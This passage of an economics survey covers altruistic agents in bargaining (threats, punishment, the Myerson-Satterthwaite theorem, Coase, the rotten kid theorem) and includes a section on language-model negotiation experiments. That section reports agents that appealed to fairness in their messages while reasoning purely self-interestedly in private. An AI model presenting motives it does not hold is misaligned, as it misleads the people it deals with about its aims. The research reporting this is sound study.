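Two agents with equal welfare weights have the same incentive to threaten as self-interested agents. The Nash split still gives them equal material gains, so the threat still raises agent 1's payoff from 36 to 55. With weights of 0.25, its objective rises from 52 to about 66. Altruism does make agent 1 more inclined to back down if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would lower its objective by 10 if it were self-interested and by 22 with a weight of 0.25, so the altruist needs a stronger commitment. If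 its code fixes the response and the other side can verify this, its altruism does not protect the other side.

### Threats to harm oneself

A self-interested agent has no reason to care if its counterpart threatens to damage itself, but an altruist does. Suppose the counterpart will inflict a loss of H on itself unless the altruist pays it t. Paying lowers the altruist's objective by t − wt, because it values some of what the counterpart receives. Refusing lowers it by wH. The altruist will therefore pay up to

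wH/(1 − w)

To avert a loss of 60 to its counterpart, an agent would pay the counterpart up to 20 if it gives the counterpart's welfare a weight of 0.25. The limit rises to 60 at a weight of 0.5 and 240 at a weight of 0.8. Above 0.5, the agent would pay more than the harm it prevents. If the payment were destroyed instead of going to the counterpart, the agent would pay at most wH, the weight times the loss, which is 15 at a weight of 0.25.

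The same formula explains the concession in the ultimatum game. If the responder refuses an offer of 40, the proposer loses the whole 40-unit surplus, and a responder with a weight of 0.25 will give up as much as 13.3 units to prevent that loss.

Threats of self-harm have their own credibility problem, because a self-interested agent would rather not hurt itself once the altruist has refused its demand. The agent can avoid this problem by harming itself before it bargains. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game gives up its outside option of 20 before making its offer. The responder with a weight of 0.25 now accepts 20 instead of 26.7, so the proposer keeps 80 instead of 73.3. Against a self-interested responder, the proposer would keep 60 either way.

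An altruist might avoid such pressure by moving first. Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, finds that an altruist that moves first can reach its own best outcome if and only if a selfish agent's action affects, at the margin, only that agent's own payoff. Self-harm meets this condition. An altruist that moves second faces the Samaritan's dilemma, in which others have a reason to put themselves in need because they expect help.

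### Punishment in repeated play

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. A set of results known as the folk theorem shows that this can work even among self-interested players who would cheat in a single encounter, provided they are patient enough.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism can undermine cooperation that depends on the threat of punishment. Altruists may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. Punishment may also hurt less, because altruists treat each other fairly well even after cooperation ends. They also argue that altruists are open to exploitation and may take undesirable actions to discourage it, which can leave everyone worse off.

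Povey's *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (2020) turns the argument about punishment into a general model, illustrated with an island of beer drinkers. Each turn, one islander finishes a bottle and either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it lowers the neighbour's welfare by 1, while walking to the bin lowers the drinker's own welfare by between 0 and 1. To prevent littering, the islanders threaten that everyone who later finishes a beer will throw the bottle into the offender's garden.

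Altruism reduces the temptation to litter, because the thrower cares about the neighbour. It also makes the others less willing to punish, and it makes punishment less severe, because the offender puts some value on its punishers being spared their walks.

A calculation for a simple version shows how these effects combine. Suppose every islander has the same weight w, all lengths of walk are equally likely, and everyone discounts each later turn by d. An islander facing the longest walk gains 1 − w by littering. If the others punish only when they want to, a bottle arrives each turn with probability 1 − w. Each bottle costs the offender 1 minus w times the average walk saved, which is (1 + w)/2. The discounted cost outweighs the gain when

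[d/(1 − d)]·[1 − w(1 + w)/2] ≥ 1

The islanders can also make punishment compulsory, by punishing anyone who fails to punish. The offender then gets a bottle every turn, and deterring it requires d to be at least (1 − w)/(2 − 1.5w). But an islander sitting right next to the bin has nothing to gain by throwing, and will only obey if d is at least w. The lowest discount factors that keep the island clean are:

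| Welfare weight | Punishing is voluntary | Punishing is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With voluntary punishment, more altruistic islanders need more patience to keep the island clean. With compulsory punishment, moderate altruism helps because it reduces temptation but still lets the islanders make each other punish. Povey studies more elaborate punishments and similarly finds that, under fairly mild assumptions, there is a "Goldilocks" level of altruism above which full cooperation becomes impossible.

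How much this matters depends on what happens when cooperation fails. Without punishment, an islander litters only when the burden of the walk exceeds w, so the average waste per turn in the simple version is (1 − w)²/2. This is 0.5 for egoists but only 0.045 when w is 0.7. Povey argues that the loss from excessive altruism is often more than negligible. In this example, though, altruists without punishment do much better than egoists without it, and worse only than groups whose threats work.

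Experiments with people suggest that altruism matters more where threats can't sustain cooperation. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how much people gave away in a dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum, with how they played a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those who gave more also cooperated more, but only when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium.

### Concern that depends on conduct

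A principal could strengthen an altruistic agent's weak bargaining position by limiting which offers it may accept. In the ultimatum game, an instruction to refuse anything below 40 would raise the responder's payoff from 26.7 to 40 if the proposer knew about the instruction and believed it. A proposer that didn't know might offer 26.7, the responder would refuse, and the agents would lose a deal worth 40 units.

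Wanting to keep one's word can also serve as a commitment. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson ran experiments in which one party invested first and the other could then exploit that investment. Both promises and threats reduced this problem, but the trading partners' promises were more credible than the investors' threats. To explain this, they propose a model in which people care about both fairness and keeping their word. In the model, fair-minded people's promises to behave fairly are more credible, but their threats to punish unfairness are less credible. An altruist that bargains badly with threats may therefore still do well where it needs others to trust it.

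Another remedy is to make the welfare weight depend on how the other side behaves. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game has a weight of 0.25 when the offer is at least 40 and 0 when it is lower. It will refuse anything below 40 without any outside commitment, because refusing serves its objective. If its weight instead becomes −0.25 whenever the offer is below 50, it will refuse anything below 48. Its principal gets more this way if the proposer knows the rule, but the responder would also refuse an offer of 45, even though 45 is better for its principal than no deal.

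Conditional concern doesn't solve the problem if it is simply added to unconditional altruism. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, modelled people who contribute to a shared project and can then pay to punish each other. Each member's concern for another is proportional to

a + r(2e − 1)

where a is unconditional altruism, r is the strength of reciprocity, and e is the other member's contribution, from 0 to 1. A member punishes anyone who contributes less than (r − a)/(2r), so more altruistic groups tolerate lower contributions.

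Suppose reciprocity r is 0.4, each unit contributed pays every member 0.3, and contributing e costs e²/2. Solving Hwang and Bowles's model with these numbers shows that members without unconditional altruism contribute 0.5 to avoid punishment. As altruism a rises to 0.16, contributions fall to 0.3, which is what self-interested members would contribute without any threat. Above 0.16, altruism itself motivates larger contributions, but they don't return to 0.5 until a reaches about 0.67. Hwang and Bowles show that altruism does harm over a wider range when reciprocity is stronger.

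Hwang and Bowles cite a 2009 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. This supports the idea that altruism weakens punishment, though the effect is small. Their model also assumes that people want to punish free riders for its own sake. They defend this assumption with a one-shot experiment from 2005, in which 60 per cent of cooperators punished defectors even though doing so could neither influence later behaviour nor narrow the gap in payoffs. An artificial agent that places a fixed, positive weight on others' welfare has no motive to punish for its own sake.

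Concern could also build up through cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, self-interested players defect throughout. They defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, suppose that cooperating makes defection less and less attractive. Players who have cooperated for long enough may then prefer to keep cooperating near the end. A player who defects in the first round would lose that later cooperation, so the threat to stop cooperating can deter defection from the start.

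## Bargaining when values and costs are private

In the bargaining so far, each agent knew what a deal was worth to the other. Usually, though, a seller doesn't know the most the buyer would pay, and the buyer doesn't know the least the seller would take. Each also has a reason to misstate its limit. As a result, a deal that would benefit both can fail even if neither makes a mistake.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

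In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one buyer and one seller of a single item. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent, and each trader knows only its own. A trade is worthwhile when v is greater than c. They proved that, in general, no trading procedure for self-interested traders completes exactly the worthwhile trades unless an outsider subsidises it or forces the traders to take part.

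The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) states this condition as an overlap between the possible values and the possible costs. If every buyer valued the item above 60 and no seller's cost exceeded 50, a fixed price of 55 would complete every trade. The theorem also depends on private information. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) points out that a suitable price would be enough if the buyer's value and the seller's cost were both public.

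The theorem covers long haggling as well as single bids. For any procedure, we can imagine a mediator who asks for the buyer's true value and the seller's true cost, then plays the procedure for them as they would have played it, so neither has a reason to lie. If an efficient procedure existed, a mediator could therefore also arrange efficient trade using honest answers. Proving the theorem only requires showing that no mediator can do this.

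Getting honest reports from both traders costs the mediator money. For example, the mediator could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost, c, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, v. Neither trader could then improve its own price by lying, but the mediator would lose v − c on every trade.

### Shading in a double auction

Without a subsidy, the buyer offers less than its value and the seller asks for more than its cost. A standard example is the double auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint between the two.

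A self-interested buyer that values a good at 0.8 should bid slightly less than 0.8. It gives up only deals at a price of almost 0.8, which are worth almost nothing to it, and it pays less in all the others. The seller has the same incentive to ask for more than its cost. When both do this, they miss trades in which the buyer's value is only a little above the seller's cost.

Now give both agents a welfare weight of w on the other's material gain. Shading becomes less attractive, because a lower price takes money from a seller whose gain the buyer also counts, and a lost trade hurts the seller as well. To calculate how much less they shade, we can look for a pair of linear bidding rules from which neither agent would want to depart. The solution is

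bid = (1 + 2w)/(12 + 6w) + 2v/3

ask = 3/(12 + 6w) + 2c/3

The agents therefore trade when v exceeds c by at least

g = (1 − w)/(4 + 2w)

We can check the buyer's rule for a weight of 0.25 and a value of 0.8, where the bid is 0.644. Suppose the buyer raises its bid by a tiny amount e. The probability of trade rises by 1.5e, and each extra trade is worth 0.158 to the buyer, counting a quarter of the seller's gain, so the buyer gains 0.2375e. It also pays e/2 more in the trades it would have made anyway, which happen with probability 0.633. Each extra unit it pays lowers its objective by 0.75, so it loses 0.2375e. The gain and loss are equal, so the buyer has no reason to change its bid.

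The agents realise a fraction 1 − 3g² + 2g³ of the possible surplus and complete a fraction (1 − g)² of the worthwhile trades.

| Weight of both agents | Smallest gain that leads to a trade | Worthwhile trades completed | Possible surplus realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 56% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 69% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.036 | 93% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

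For example, suppose a buyer values a good at 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.6. If both are self-interested, the buyer bids 0.617 and the seller asks 0.65, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. If each gives the other's welfare a weight of 0.25, the buyer bids 0.644, the seller asks 0.622, and they trade at 0.633. Moderate concern provides most of the benefit, because the trades that agents still miss at higher weights are worth little.

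Altruism doesn't make the bids honest. As the weights approach 1, a buyer with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.7, and a seller with a cost of 0.6 asks about 0.567. Trade becomes efficient because both agents distort their figures in the same way, so the bid exceeds the ask exactly when the value exceeds the cost. Honest behaviour can also be inefficient. If the agents could trade only at 0.5, neither could gain by misstating its value or cost, but they would realise only 75 per cent of the possible surplus.

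As in the ultimatum game, one side loses money on some of the extra trades. With weights of 0.25, a buyer with a value of 0.2 and a seller with a cost of 0 trade at 0.233, so the buyer's principal loses 0.033 and the seller's principal gains 0.233.

### Whether another procedure could do better

No other trading rule improves on the double auction in this example. For traders to be honest, a rule must leave each trader at least as well off as if that trader had claimed a slightly lower value or a slightly higher cost. In the uniform case, the rewards for honesty average 1 − (v − c) per trade, measured in the agents' objectives. A trade adds (1 + w)(v − c) to the sum of the two objectives, because each agent also counts the other's gain.

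If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average gain would be 1/3. Each trade would then add (1 + w)/3 on average and require rewards of 2/3, which are equal only when w is 1. At lower weights, a rule without a subsidy has to drop some trades. Dropping the least valuable ones until the totals balance gives the same gap, (1 − w)/(4 + 2w). So the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem shrinks as altruism increases, but disappears only when the agents care equally about both sides.

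Kucuksenel's *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2012) treats the problem more generally, characterising the best available mechanisms when agents with private information care about one another's well-being.

This calculation assumes that each agent knows how much the other cares. *Efficient Incentives with Social Preferences* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that groups of at least three agents with large enough endowments can still solve any allocation problem efficiently without a subsidy. The result doesn't cover a single buyer and seller.

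The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader however much money the trader has. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two traders can trade efficiently despite private information if they are sufficiently risk-averse, or if what they are willing to pay depends strongly enough on their wealth.

### Where altruism falls short

The double-auction calculation covers only one equilibrium, and a game can have worse ones. In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) works out which equilibria altruism removes. In his game, the seller posts a price and the buyer simultaneously sets the highest price it will accept. They trade at the seller's price if it is within the buyer's limit. Each agent is equally likely to be the buyer or the seller and chooses a strategy for each role in advance. His altruism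 parameter is the same as the welfare weight.

Self-interested agents can fail to trade in this game even when values and costs are public. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the seller asks for 120 and the buyer accepts at most 30, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Altruism rules this out when the weight on the other agent's welfare is greater than the cost divided by the value, which is 0.4 here. Above that weight, the seller would rather give the item away than keep it, so no limit the buyer sets is too low for the seller. If the item cost the seller 90, the weight would have to exceed 0.9.

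Suppose the buyer privately values the item at either 100 or 60, with equal probability, and it still costs 40. A seller might ask for 90 and sell only to high-value buyers, which wastes a quarter of the possible surplus. Rivero-Wildemauwe proves that such outcomes remain possible at every weight below 1.

At high weights, though, these outcomes require very strange prices. With a weight of 0.9, the buyer who values the item at 60 would pay up to 240 because it cares so much about the seller's gain. The seller would have to ask for more than 240 to exclude this buyer, and the buyer who values the item at 100 would have to pay that price. If prices could not exceed 100, the seller could not exclude the buyer who values the item at 60 at weights above two-thirds.

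Rivero-Wildemauwe also considers hidden quality, where the seller knows whether the item is good or bad and the buyer doesn't. Suppose a good item costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, while a bad one costs 20 and is worth 40. If fewer than a third of items are good, a self-interested buyer won't pay 60 for an item of unknown quality, so good items go unsold. At a weight of 0.25, the agents can trade both kinds however rare good items are. At weights of 0.6 or more, trading both is the only equilibrium outcome.

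An efficient result is harder to get when bad items shouldn't be sold at all. Suppose a bad item costs the seller 40 and is worth only 20 to the buyer, while good items are as before. A self-interested seller won't withhold bad items, since any price that covers the cost of a good item also makes a profit on a bad one. Sellers with a weight above 0.25 may withhold them, because they count the buyer's loss. But if at least two-thirds of items are good, every weight below 1 still has equilibria in which sellers sell both kinds. Above a weight of 0.75, these equilibria again need prices higher than a good item is worth.

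### Agents that ask what would happen if everyone did the same

Rivero-Wildemauwe contrasts altruists with agents whose morality resembles Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could want everyone to follow. Such an agent maximises

(1 − k)·(its own expected payoff) + k·(what it would get if the other agent used the same strategy)

where k, between 0 and 1, is its degree of morality. It doesn't value the other agent's actual payoff at all.

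This kind of morality is very effective against deadlock. An agent that asks for 120 as a seller but would pay at most 30 as a buyer can see that two agents like itself would never trade. It can close this gap at little or no material cost. When trade is always worthwhile and the buyer knows the item's quality, every equilibrium is efficient for any k strictly between 0 and 1, including when the buyer's value is private.

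Rivero-Wildemauwe concludes that altruism is much less capable than morality of removing inefficiency. This is convincing for deadlock and for the exclusion of low-value buyers, but the comparison is less one-sided when quality is hidden. In the first example, when fewer than a third of items are good, the game between moral agents has no equilibrium in pure strategies (those that don't randomise), while altruists with a weight of 0.25 can trade both kinds. In the second example, moral agents can reach the efficient outcome only if k is at least 0.5. We can't compare this threshold directly with the altruists' 0.25, because the two parameters measure different things.

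The Kantian result also relies on agents choosing their strategies before they know their roles. A procurement agent that only buys has no selling price of its own to compare with its limit.

### Language models haggling over one item

Two sets of experiments have tested language models in bargaining with private information. In both, the researchers told the agents to pursue their own payoffs, so neither tested deliberately altruistic agents. Any concern for the other side would have to come from the models' training.

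In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over the price of an item. The buyer's value and the seller's cost each took one of ten amounts from $1,000 to $1,900, and the researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. They told the agents to be aggressive, patient and completely rational, and did not tell either agent the other's figure.

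The agents traded in 91.8 per cent of cases where the value exceeded the cost, and realised 92.7 per cent of the possible gains. Deng and colleagues compare this with a theoretical maximum of about 74 per cent, from work by Blumrosen and Mizrahi, but they warn that the theoretical models aren't directly comparable to their setting.

The comparison makes the agents look better than it should, because 74 per cent is the limit for the least favourable distribution of values and costs. The limit is higher for some other distributions, since self-interested traders reach 84 per cent in the double auction above.

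The same reasoning about rewards for honesty gives the limit for the ten amounts in this experiment. In steps of $100, a pair whose value is k steps above its cost produces a gain of k and requires rewards of 9 − k. The 45 worthwhile pairs produce gains of 165 but require rewards of 240. If we drop the nine pairs one step apart and 30 per cent of the trades between pairs two steps apart, both totals become 151.2. The best possible rule for self-interested traders who know how likely each amount is would therefore realise 91.6 per cent of the gains. Gemini's 92.7 per cent is only about one point higher.

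Gemini's failures also don't look like ordinary shading. The best rule would complete only 75 per cent of the worthwhile trades, missing the least valuable ones. The Gemini agents completed more, but Deng and colleagues found that the chance of a deal was fairly stable across combinations of value and cost, so the agents missed some valuable trades. In one conversation, a seller with a cost of $1,000 turned down $1,050 and kept asking for more until the buyer, who could have paid $1,100, walked away.

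Candour about their limits can't explain why the agents agreed so often. They could only make offers, accept, reject or leave, so they had no way to state their true limits. In the published conversations, the sellers opened at $2,000 when their cost was $1,000.

The agents also showed little sign of concern for each other. When the buyer's value was below the seller's cost, they still traded about 5 per cent of the time. In these trades, one side loses more than the other gains, so the losing side would never knowingly agree if it gave the other's welfare a weight of 1 or less. Some agents accepted a price beyond their limit because it was close, which looks like a failure to apply the instruction.

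The more likely explanation is that the agents kept making concessions until their offers met. The instructions gave no figure for the cost of delay, so the agents had little reason to stop. Perfectly strategic traders would hold out more often, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that traders correctly anticipate each other's strategies. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) cites a 2022 result by Kneeland that efficient trade becomes possible without that assumption. Efficient trade between imperfectly strategic agents therefore doesn't show that they care about each other.

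### Supply contracts with a Bayesian benchmark

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for 60. The buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely.

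Some contract is worthwhile whether demand is high or low, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem doesn't arise. Liang and Xu calculated what fully rational traders would do if they updated their beliefs from each other's offers. These traders always agree, after 1.25 rounds on average, and capture almost all of the possible surplus.

The language models fell short of this benchmark. In the main 2,160 negotiations, where each model faced a copy of itself, they agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and realised 95.4 per cent of the surplus, but took an average of 2.98 rounds. The prompts gave discount factors between 0.4 and 0.9 per round. After discounting, the models kept 66.2 per cent of the surplus, compared with 96.4 per cent for the benchmark. A round between language models takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

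Of the 4.6 percentage points lost before discounting, 2.9 came from poor contract terms, 1.1 from failed deals, and 0.6 from deals that lost money for one party. The loss-making deals are the hardest to interpret, because altruists also make some. The 138 loss-making deals each wasted, on average, less than a tenth of the possible surplus, so they mostly moved money from one side to the other.

Error explains the loss-making deals better than altruism does. Almost all of them involved the weakest tier of models. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36.2 per cent of its negotiations, while the flagship models made none. Buyers, who had to estimate their expected sales, accepted losses more often than sellers, who only had to compare the payment with their costs. The prompts also told agents to refuse losses, so some of these deals may reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than bad arithmetic.

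Concern for the other side is also a poor explanation for the delays. Altruists lose even more from waiting in the alternating-offers model, yet the flagship models took the longest to agree. Some of the delay came from crude opening offers. Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units, the average of the two demand levels, instead of a contract that would lead the buyer to reveal its demand. Hard bargaining also added to the delay. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer against GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did against GPT-5.2, and it earned $251 more.

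The splits were more even than the benchmark predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers got 40 per cent of the surplus instead of the predicted 13 per cent. Mutual concern, in the form of a common welfare weight, would make the split less even. In the alternating-offers model with complete information, raising both weights from 0 to 0.25 lowers such a buyer's average share from about 11 per cent to 7 per cent, because it gives the impatient side another reason to avoid delay. A habit of splitting the surplus roughly evenly fits the results better, though not for every language model. Buyers using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91 per cent of the surplus from sellers using the same model.

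Candour seems to have helped a little. Buyers with high demand have a reason to hide it, since a seller who knows about it can ask for more. A language model that classified the messages judged that these buyers told the truth about their demand in 48 per cent of their turns on average, withheld it in 48 per cent and misrepresented it in 4 per cent. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and let the agents exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent and the share of surplus realised fell from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent, so most of the efficiency didn't depend on conversation.

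The same classifier compared the agents' messages with their private reasoning. In 56.5 per cent of turns, it found that the agent appealed to fairness in its message but reasoned in purely self-interested terms. Liang and Xu call these labels exploratory because they didn't check them against human judgements. If the labels are even roughly right, an agent's talk of fairness is poor evidence that it gives the other side's payoff any weight.

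## Property rights and choices made before the bargain

Private information can block a deal that both sides would welcome. The Coase theorem describes what bargaining would achieve without this problem or other transaction costs, given the rights that the parties hold when they start to negotiate.

### The Coase theorem

Galiani's *AI at Your Side* introduces Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" with the standard example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and trample the crops. Suppose the herd earns the rancher 60 and destroys crops worth 100. If the rancher has the right to let the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher between 60 and 100 to remove them, and both gain. If the farmer has the right to keep the cattle out, the rancher would have to pay at least 100 for permission, which is more than the herd earns. The herd is removed in both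 cases, and the right only determines who bears the cost.

*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) separates two claims. The first is that rational parties who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. The second is that they will choose the same use whoever holds the rights. The second is stronger and needs two further conditions. Roughly, the value each party puts on money must not change with its wealth, and each must be able to pay what the resource is worth to it. Suppose the farmer has only 50 in cash. It can't afford the 60 that a self-interested rancher would demand, so the herd stays if the rancher holds the right and goes if the farmer holds it.

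*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) attributes a formal version of the first condition to Hurwicz, who proved that the final use of resources does not depend on the initial rights if and only if there are no income effects. It also notes that the Coase theorem is less secure when more than two parties can form coalitions.

According to Medema, Coase used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction, not to prove a theorem, and spent about two-thirds of his article on a world in which coordination is costly.

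### Altruism and the holder of the right

Gilbert and Hayashi (2025), in *Altruism and Coasean Bargaining*, add altruism to standard bargaining models. They find that a strict interpretation of the Coase theorem holds under pure altruism, where agents value the other side's payoff, but fails under impure altruism, where they also value their own act of giving. The examples below are not from the paper, but they show how such results can arise.

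Two agents with positive welfare weights will not settle for a deal if another would give both of them more money. So if they can pay each other, they will choose the more productive use of the land, whichever of them holds the right.

Altruism lowers the price the rancher will accept. A self-interested rancher wants at least 60 to remove the herd. A rancher with a weight of 0.25 already values the farmer's saved crops at 25, and each unit of payment raises its objective by 0.75, so it would accept as little as 46.7. A farmer with only 50 in cash could then afford the deal. With a weight above 0.6, the rancher would remove the herd without payment.

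Now suppose the herd earns 100 and destroys crops worth 90, so keeping it adds 10 in total. If both parties are self-interested, the herd stays no matter who holds the right. But suppose the rancher's agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for every unit of damage it prevents by giving up its right. If the rancher holds the right, its agent earns a bonus of 18 for removing the herd, so it will accept any payment of at least 82. The farmer will pay up to 90, so the herd goes. If the farmer holds the right, the rancher's agent has nothing to give up and earns no bonus, so it buys permission for between 90 and 100, and the herd stays.

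At a payment of 86, the rancher's agent values the deal at 104, compared with 100 for keeping the herd. But the rancher gets 86 instead of 100, and the farmer gains only 4, so the two principals together lose 10.

The failure depends on what the bonus rewards. If the rancher's agent earned 0.2 per unit of its net sacrifice, after counting the farmer's payment, it would again want 100 to remove the herd, and the herd would stay under either property right. A developer who wants to reward generosity would do less damage in this case by rewarding the net sacrifice than the concession.

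Gilbert and Hayashi, in *Do Good Citizens Need Good Laws*, report a similar contrast for accidents. If a lawmaker counts everyone's preferences, sympathy for the victim changes neither the efficient damages rule nor the amount of harm. An aversion to doing harm also leaves the efficient damages unchanged, but it reduces the harm.

Their 2025 paper also finds that both kinds of altruism generally prevent private bargaining from allocating the rights themselves efficiently. One possible reason is that, with altruism, the sum of the objectives depends on how money is distributed. In the earlier example, the herd earns 60 and destroys 100. If the rancher is self-interested, the farmer has a weight of 0.25, and the rancher holds the right, the farmer pays 86.7 under the Nash bargaining solution. The farmer's objective includes a quarter of what the rancher receives, so the two objectives sum to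 21.7 more than if the farmer held the right.

A farmer that holds the right still won't give it away, because its objective would fall by 65. It also won't sell for less than 86.7, which is the most the rancher would pay, and that price would cancel the transfer, so the farmer keeps the right. On this reading, the outcome is inefficient only if efficiency means the largest sum of objectives. No trade would make both agents better off, and the principals' total payoff is the same whichever agent holds the right.

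### The rotten kid theorem

In Coase's analysis, the parties agree on what to do before they act. Often, though, one party has already acted by the time they meet, and no contract covered the action. Altruism can then partly substitute for a contract.

Gary Becker proposed the best-known result of this kind in 1974. Bergstrom (2005) states it as follows in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*: if a caring head of a family gives money to all the other members, each of them, however selfish, will maximise total family income.

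Suppose an altruist has 80 units and a self-interested agent has 20. The altruist will later divide their combined units equally, so it will give the agent 30 and both will end with 50. Before that, the agent can gain 10 by making the altruist lose 30. If it does, it will have 30 and the altruist 50, so the altruist will transfer only 10 and both will end with 40. The agent would end with 10 fewer units, so it abstains.

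The agent receives a fixed share of the pool, so it wants the pool to be as large as possible, even if it doesn't care about the altruist and the altruist makes no threats. It would also spend 10 of its own money to earn the altruist 30, because its half of the pool would rise by 10. A share smaller than half can also deter the harmful act. If the altruist started with 90 and the agent with 10, and the altruist topped the agent up to 30 per cent of the pool, the harmful act would reduce the agent's payoff from 30 to 24.

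The altruist must start with enough to give. If each starts with 50, the altruist has no reason to transfer anything. The agent can take its 10 and end with 60, while the altruist falls to 20 and can't take the money back. If the altruist prefers an equal split, the agent is strictly better off abstaining only if the altruist starts with more than 60 of the 100 units.

Becker's result also requires that the altruist give more as the pool grows, as the Cobb-Douglas altruists do by giving away a fixed share. An agent with a linear objective and a weight below 1 on the other side's payoff keeps every unit it has, so it gives the other side no reason to protect the pool.

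### When money is worth more after the wrong choice

Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, used examples to show that the theorem is false without transferable utility. Utility is transferable, roughly, when the parties can pass payoff between them at a constant rate that doesn't depend on what anyone did earlier. He also found a necessary and sufficient condition on utility functions for the kind of transferability the theorem needs.

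Idleness can break this condition. Suppose an agent can work or idle. Idling gives it time to enjoy its money, so each unit is worth 1 to it if it works and 1.5 if it idles. The two parties will have 100 units to share if it works and 75 if it idles. The altruist splits the money equally either way, as it would if it maximised the product of the two payoffs.

If the agent works, it gets 50 units. If it idles, it gets 37.5 units, which are worth 56.25 to it, so it idles. Both would be better off if the agent worked and received 60, because the agent would have 60 instead of 56.25 and the altruist 40 instead of 37.5. The altruist could promise the 60 in advance, but after the work is done it would prefer to give 50. Unless the promise is binding, the agent has no reason to believe it.

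### The Samaritan's dilemma

People who expect help may prepare too little for the future. James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975, and Lindbeck and Weibull showed in 1988 how it undermines the rotten kid theorem when people choose between spending now and later.

Suppose a recipient has 100 units now and no income later, while an altruist will have 100 units later. The recipient wants to maximise the product of what it spends in the two periods, so without help it would save 50. The altruist wants to maximise the product of the recipient's two amounts and its own spending. The altruist gives after the recipient's early spending is over, so it divides whatever the two have left equally between them.

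For every unit the recipient saves, the altruist gives half a unit less. The recipient therefore saves nothing. It spends 100 now and 50 later, a product of 5,000, and the altruist also has 50. If the recipient saved 10, it would spend 90 now and 55 later, a product of 4,950.

Both would do better if the altruist committed to giving exactly 42. The recipient would then save 29 and spend 71 in each period. Its product would rise to 5,041, and the altruist would keep 58 instead of 50.

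| Gift | Recipient saves | Recipient spends now | Recipient spends later | Altruist spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen afterwards | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed at 42 | 29 | 71 | 71 | 58 |
| Fixed at 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The altruist would like the last row best, but the recipient would rather have no commitment than a gift fixed at 33.3. The altruist would also find it hard to keep the gift fixed, because if the recipient arrives with no savings, the altruist will want to raise the gift to 50. A recipient that foresees this won't save.

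The problem is smaller when the recipient also cares about the altruist. If the recipient's objective is multiplied by the altruist's spending raised to the power of 0.5, the recipient saves 20. If the power is 1, the two agents have the same objective, and the recipient saves 33.3 without any commitment from the altruist.

Dijkstra points out that the rotten kid theorem favours an altruist that moves last, while the Samaritan's dilemma favours one that moves first. His condition for when an altruist can safely move first, introduced earlier with threats of self-harm, helps to reconcile the two. In the Samaritan's dilemma, the recipient's saving affects only the recipient once the gift is fixed, so the altruist can safely move first. In Becker's setting, the agent can also hurt the altruist. If the altruist handed over its 30 in advance, both would hold 50, and the agent would then take its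 10 at the altruist's expense.

### Exchange without a contract

Altruism can also support trade between strangers who have no contract and won't meet again. *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange* (Benjamin, 2010) studies two players who move in turn. Each can give up some of its own payoff to help the other. A second mover that cared only about its own payoff would return nothing, so a self-interested first mover would offer nothing. Trade is possible because the second mover cares about the first.

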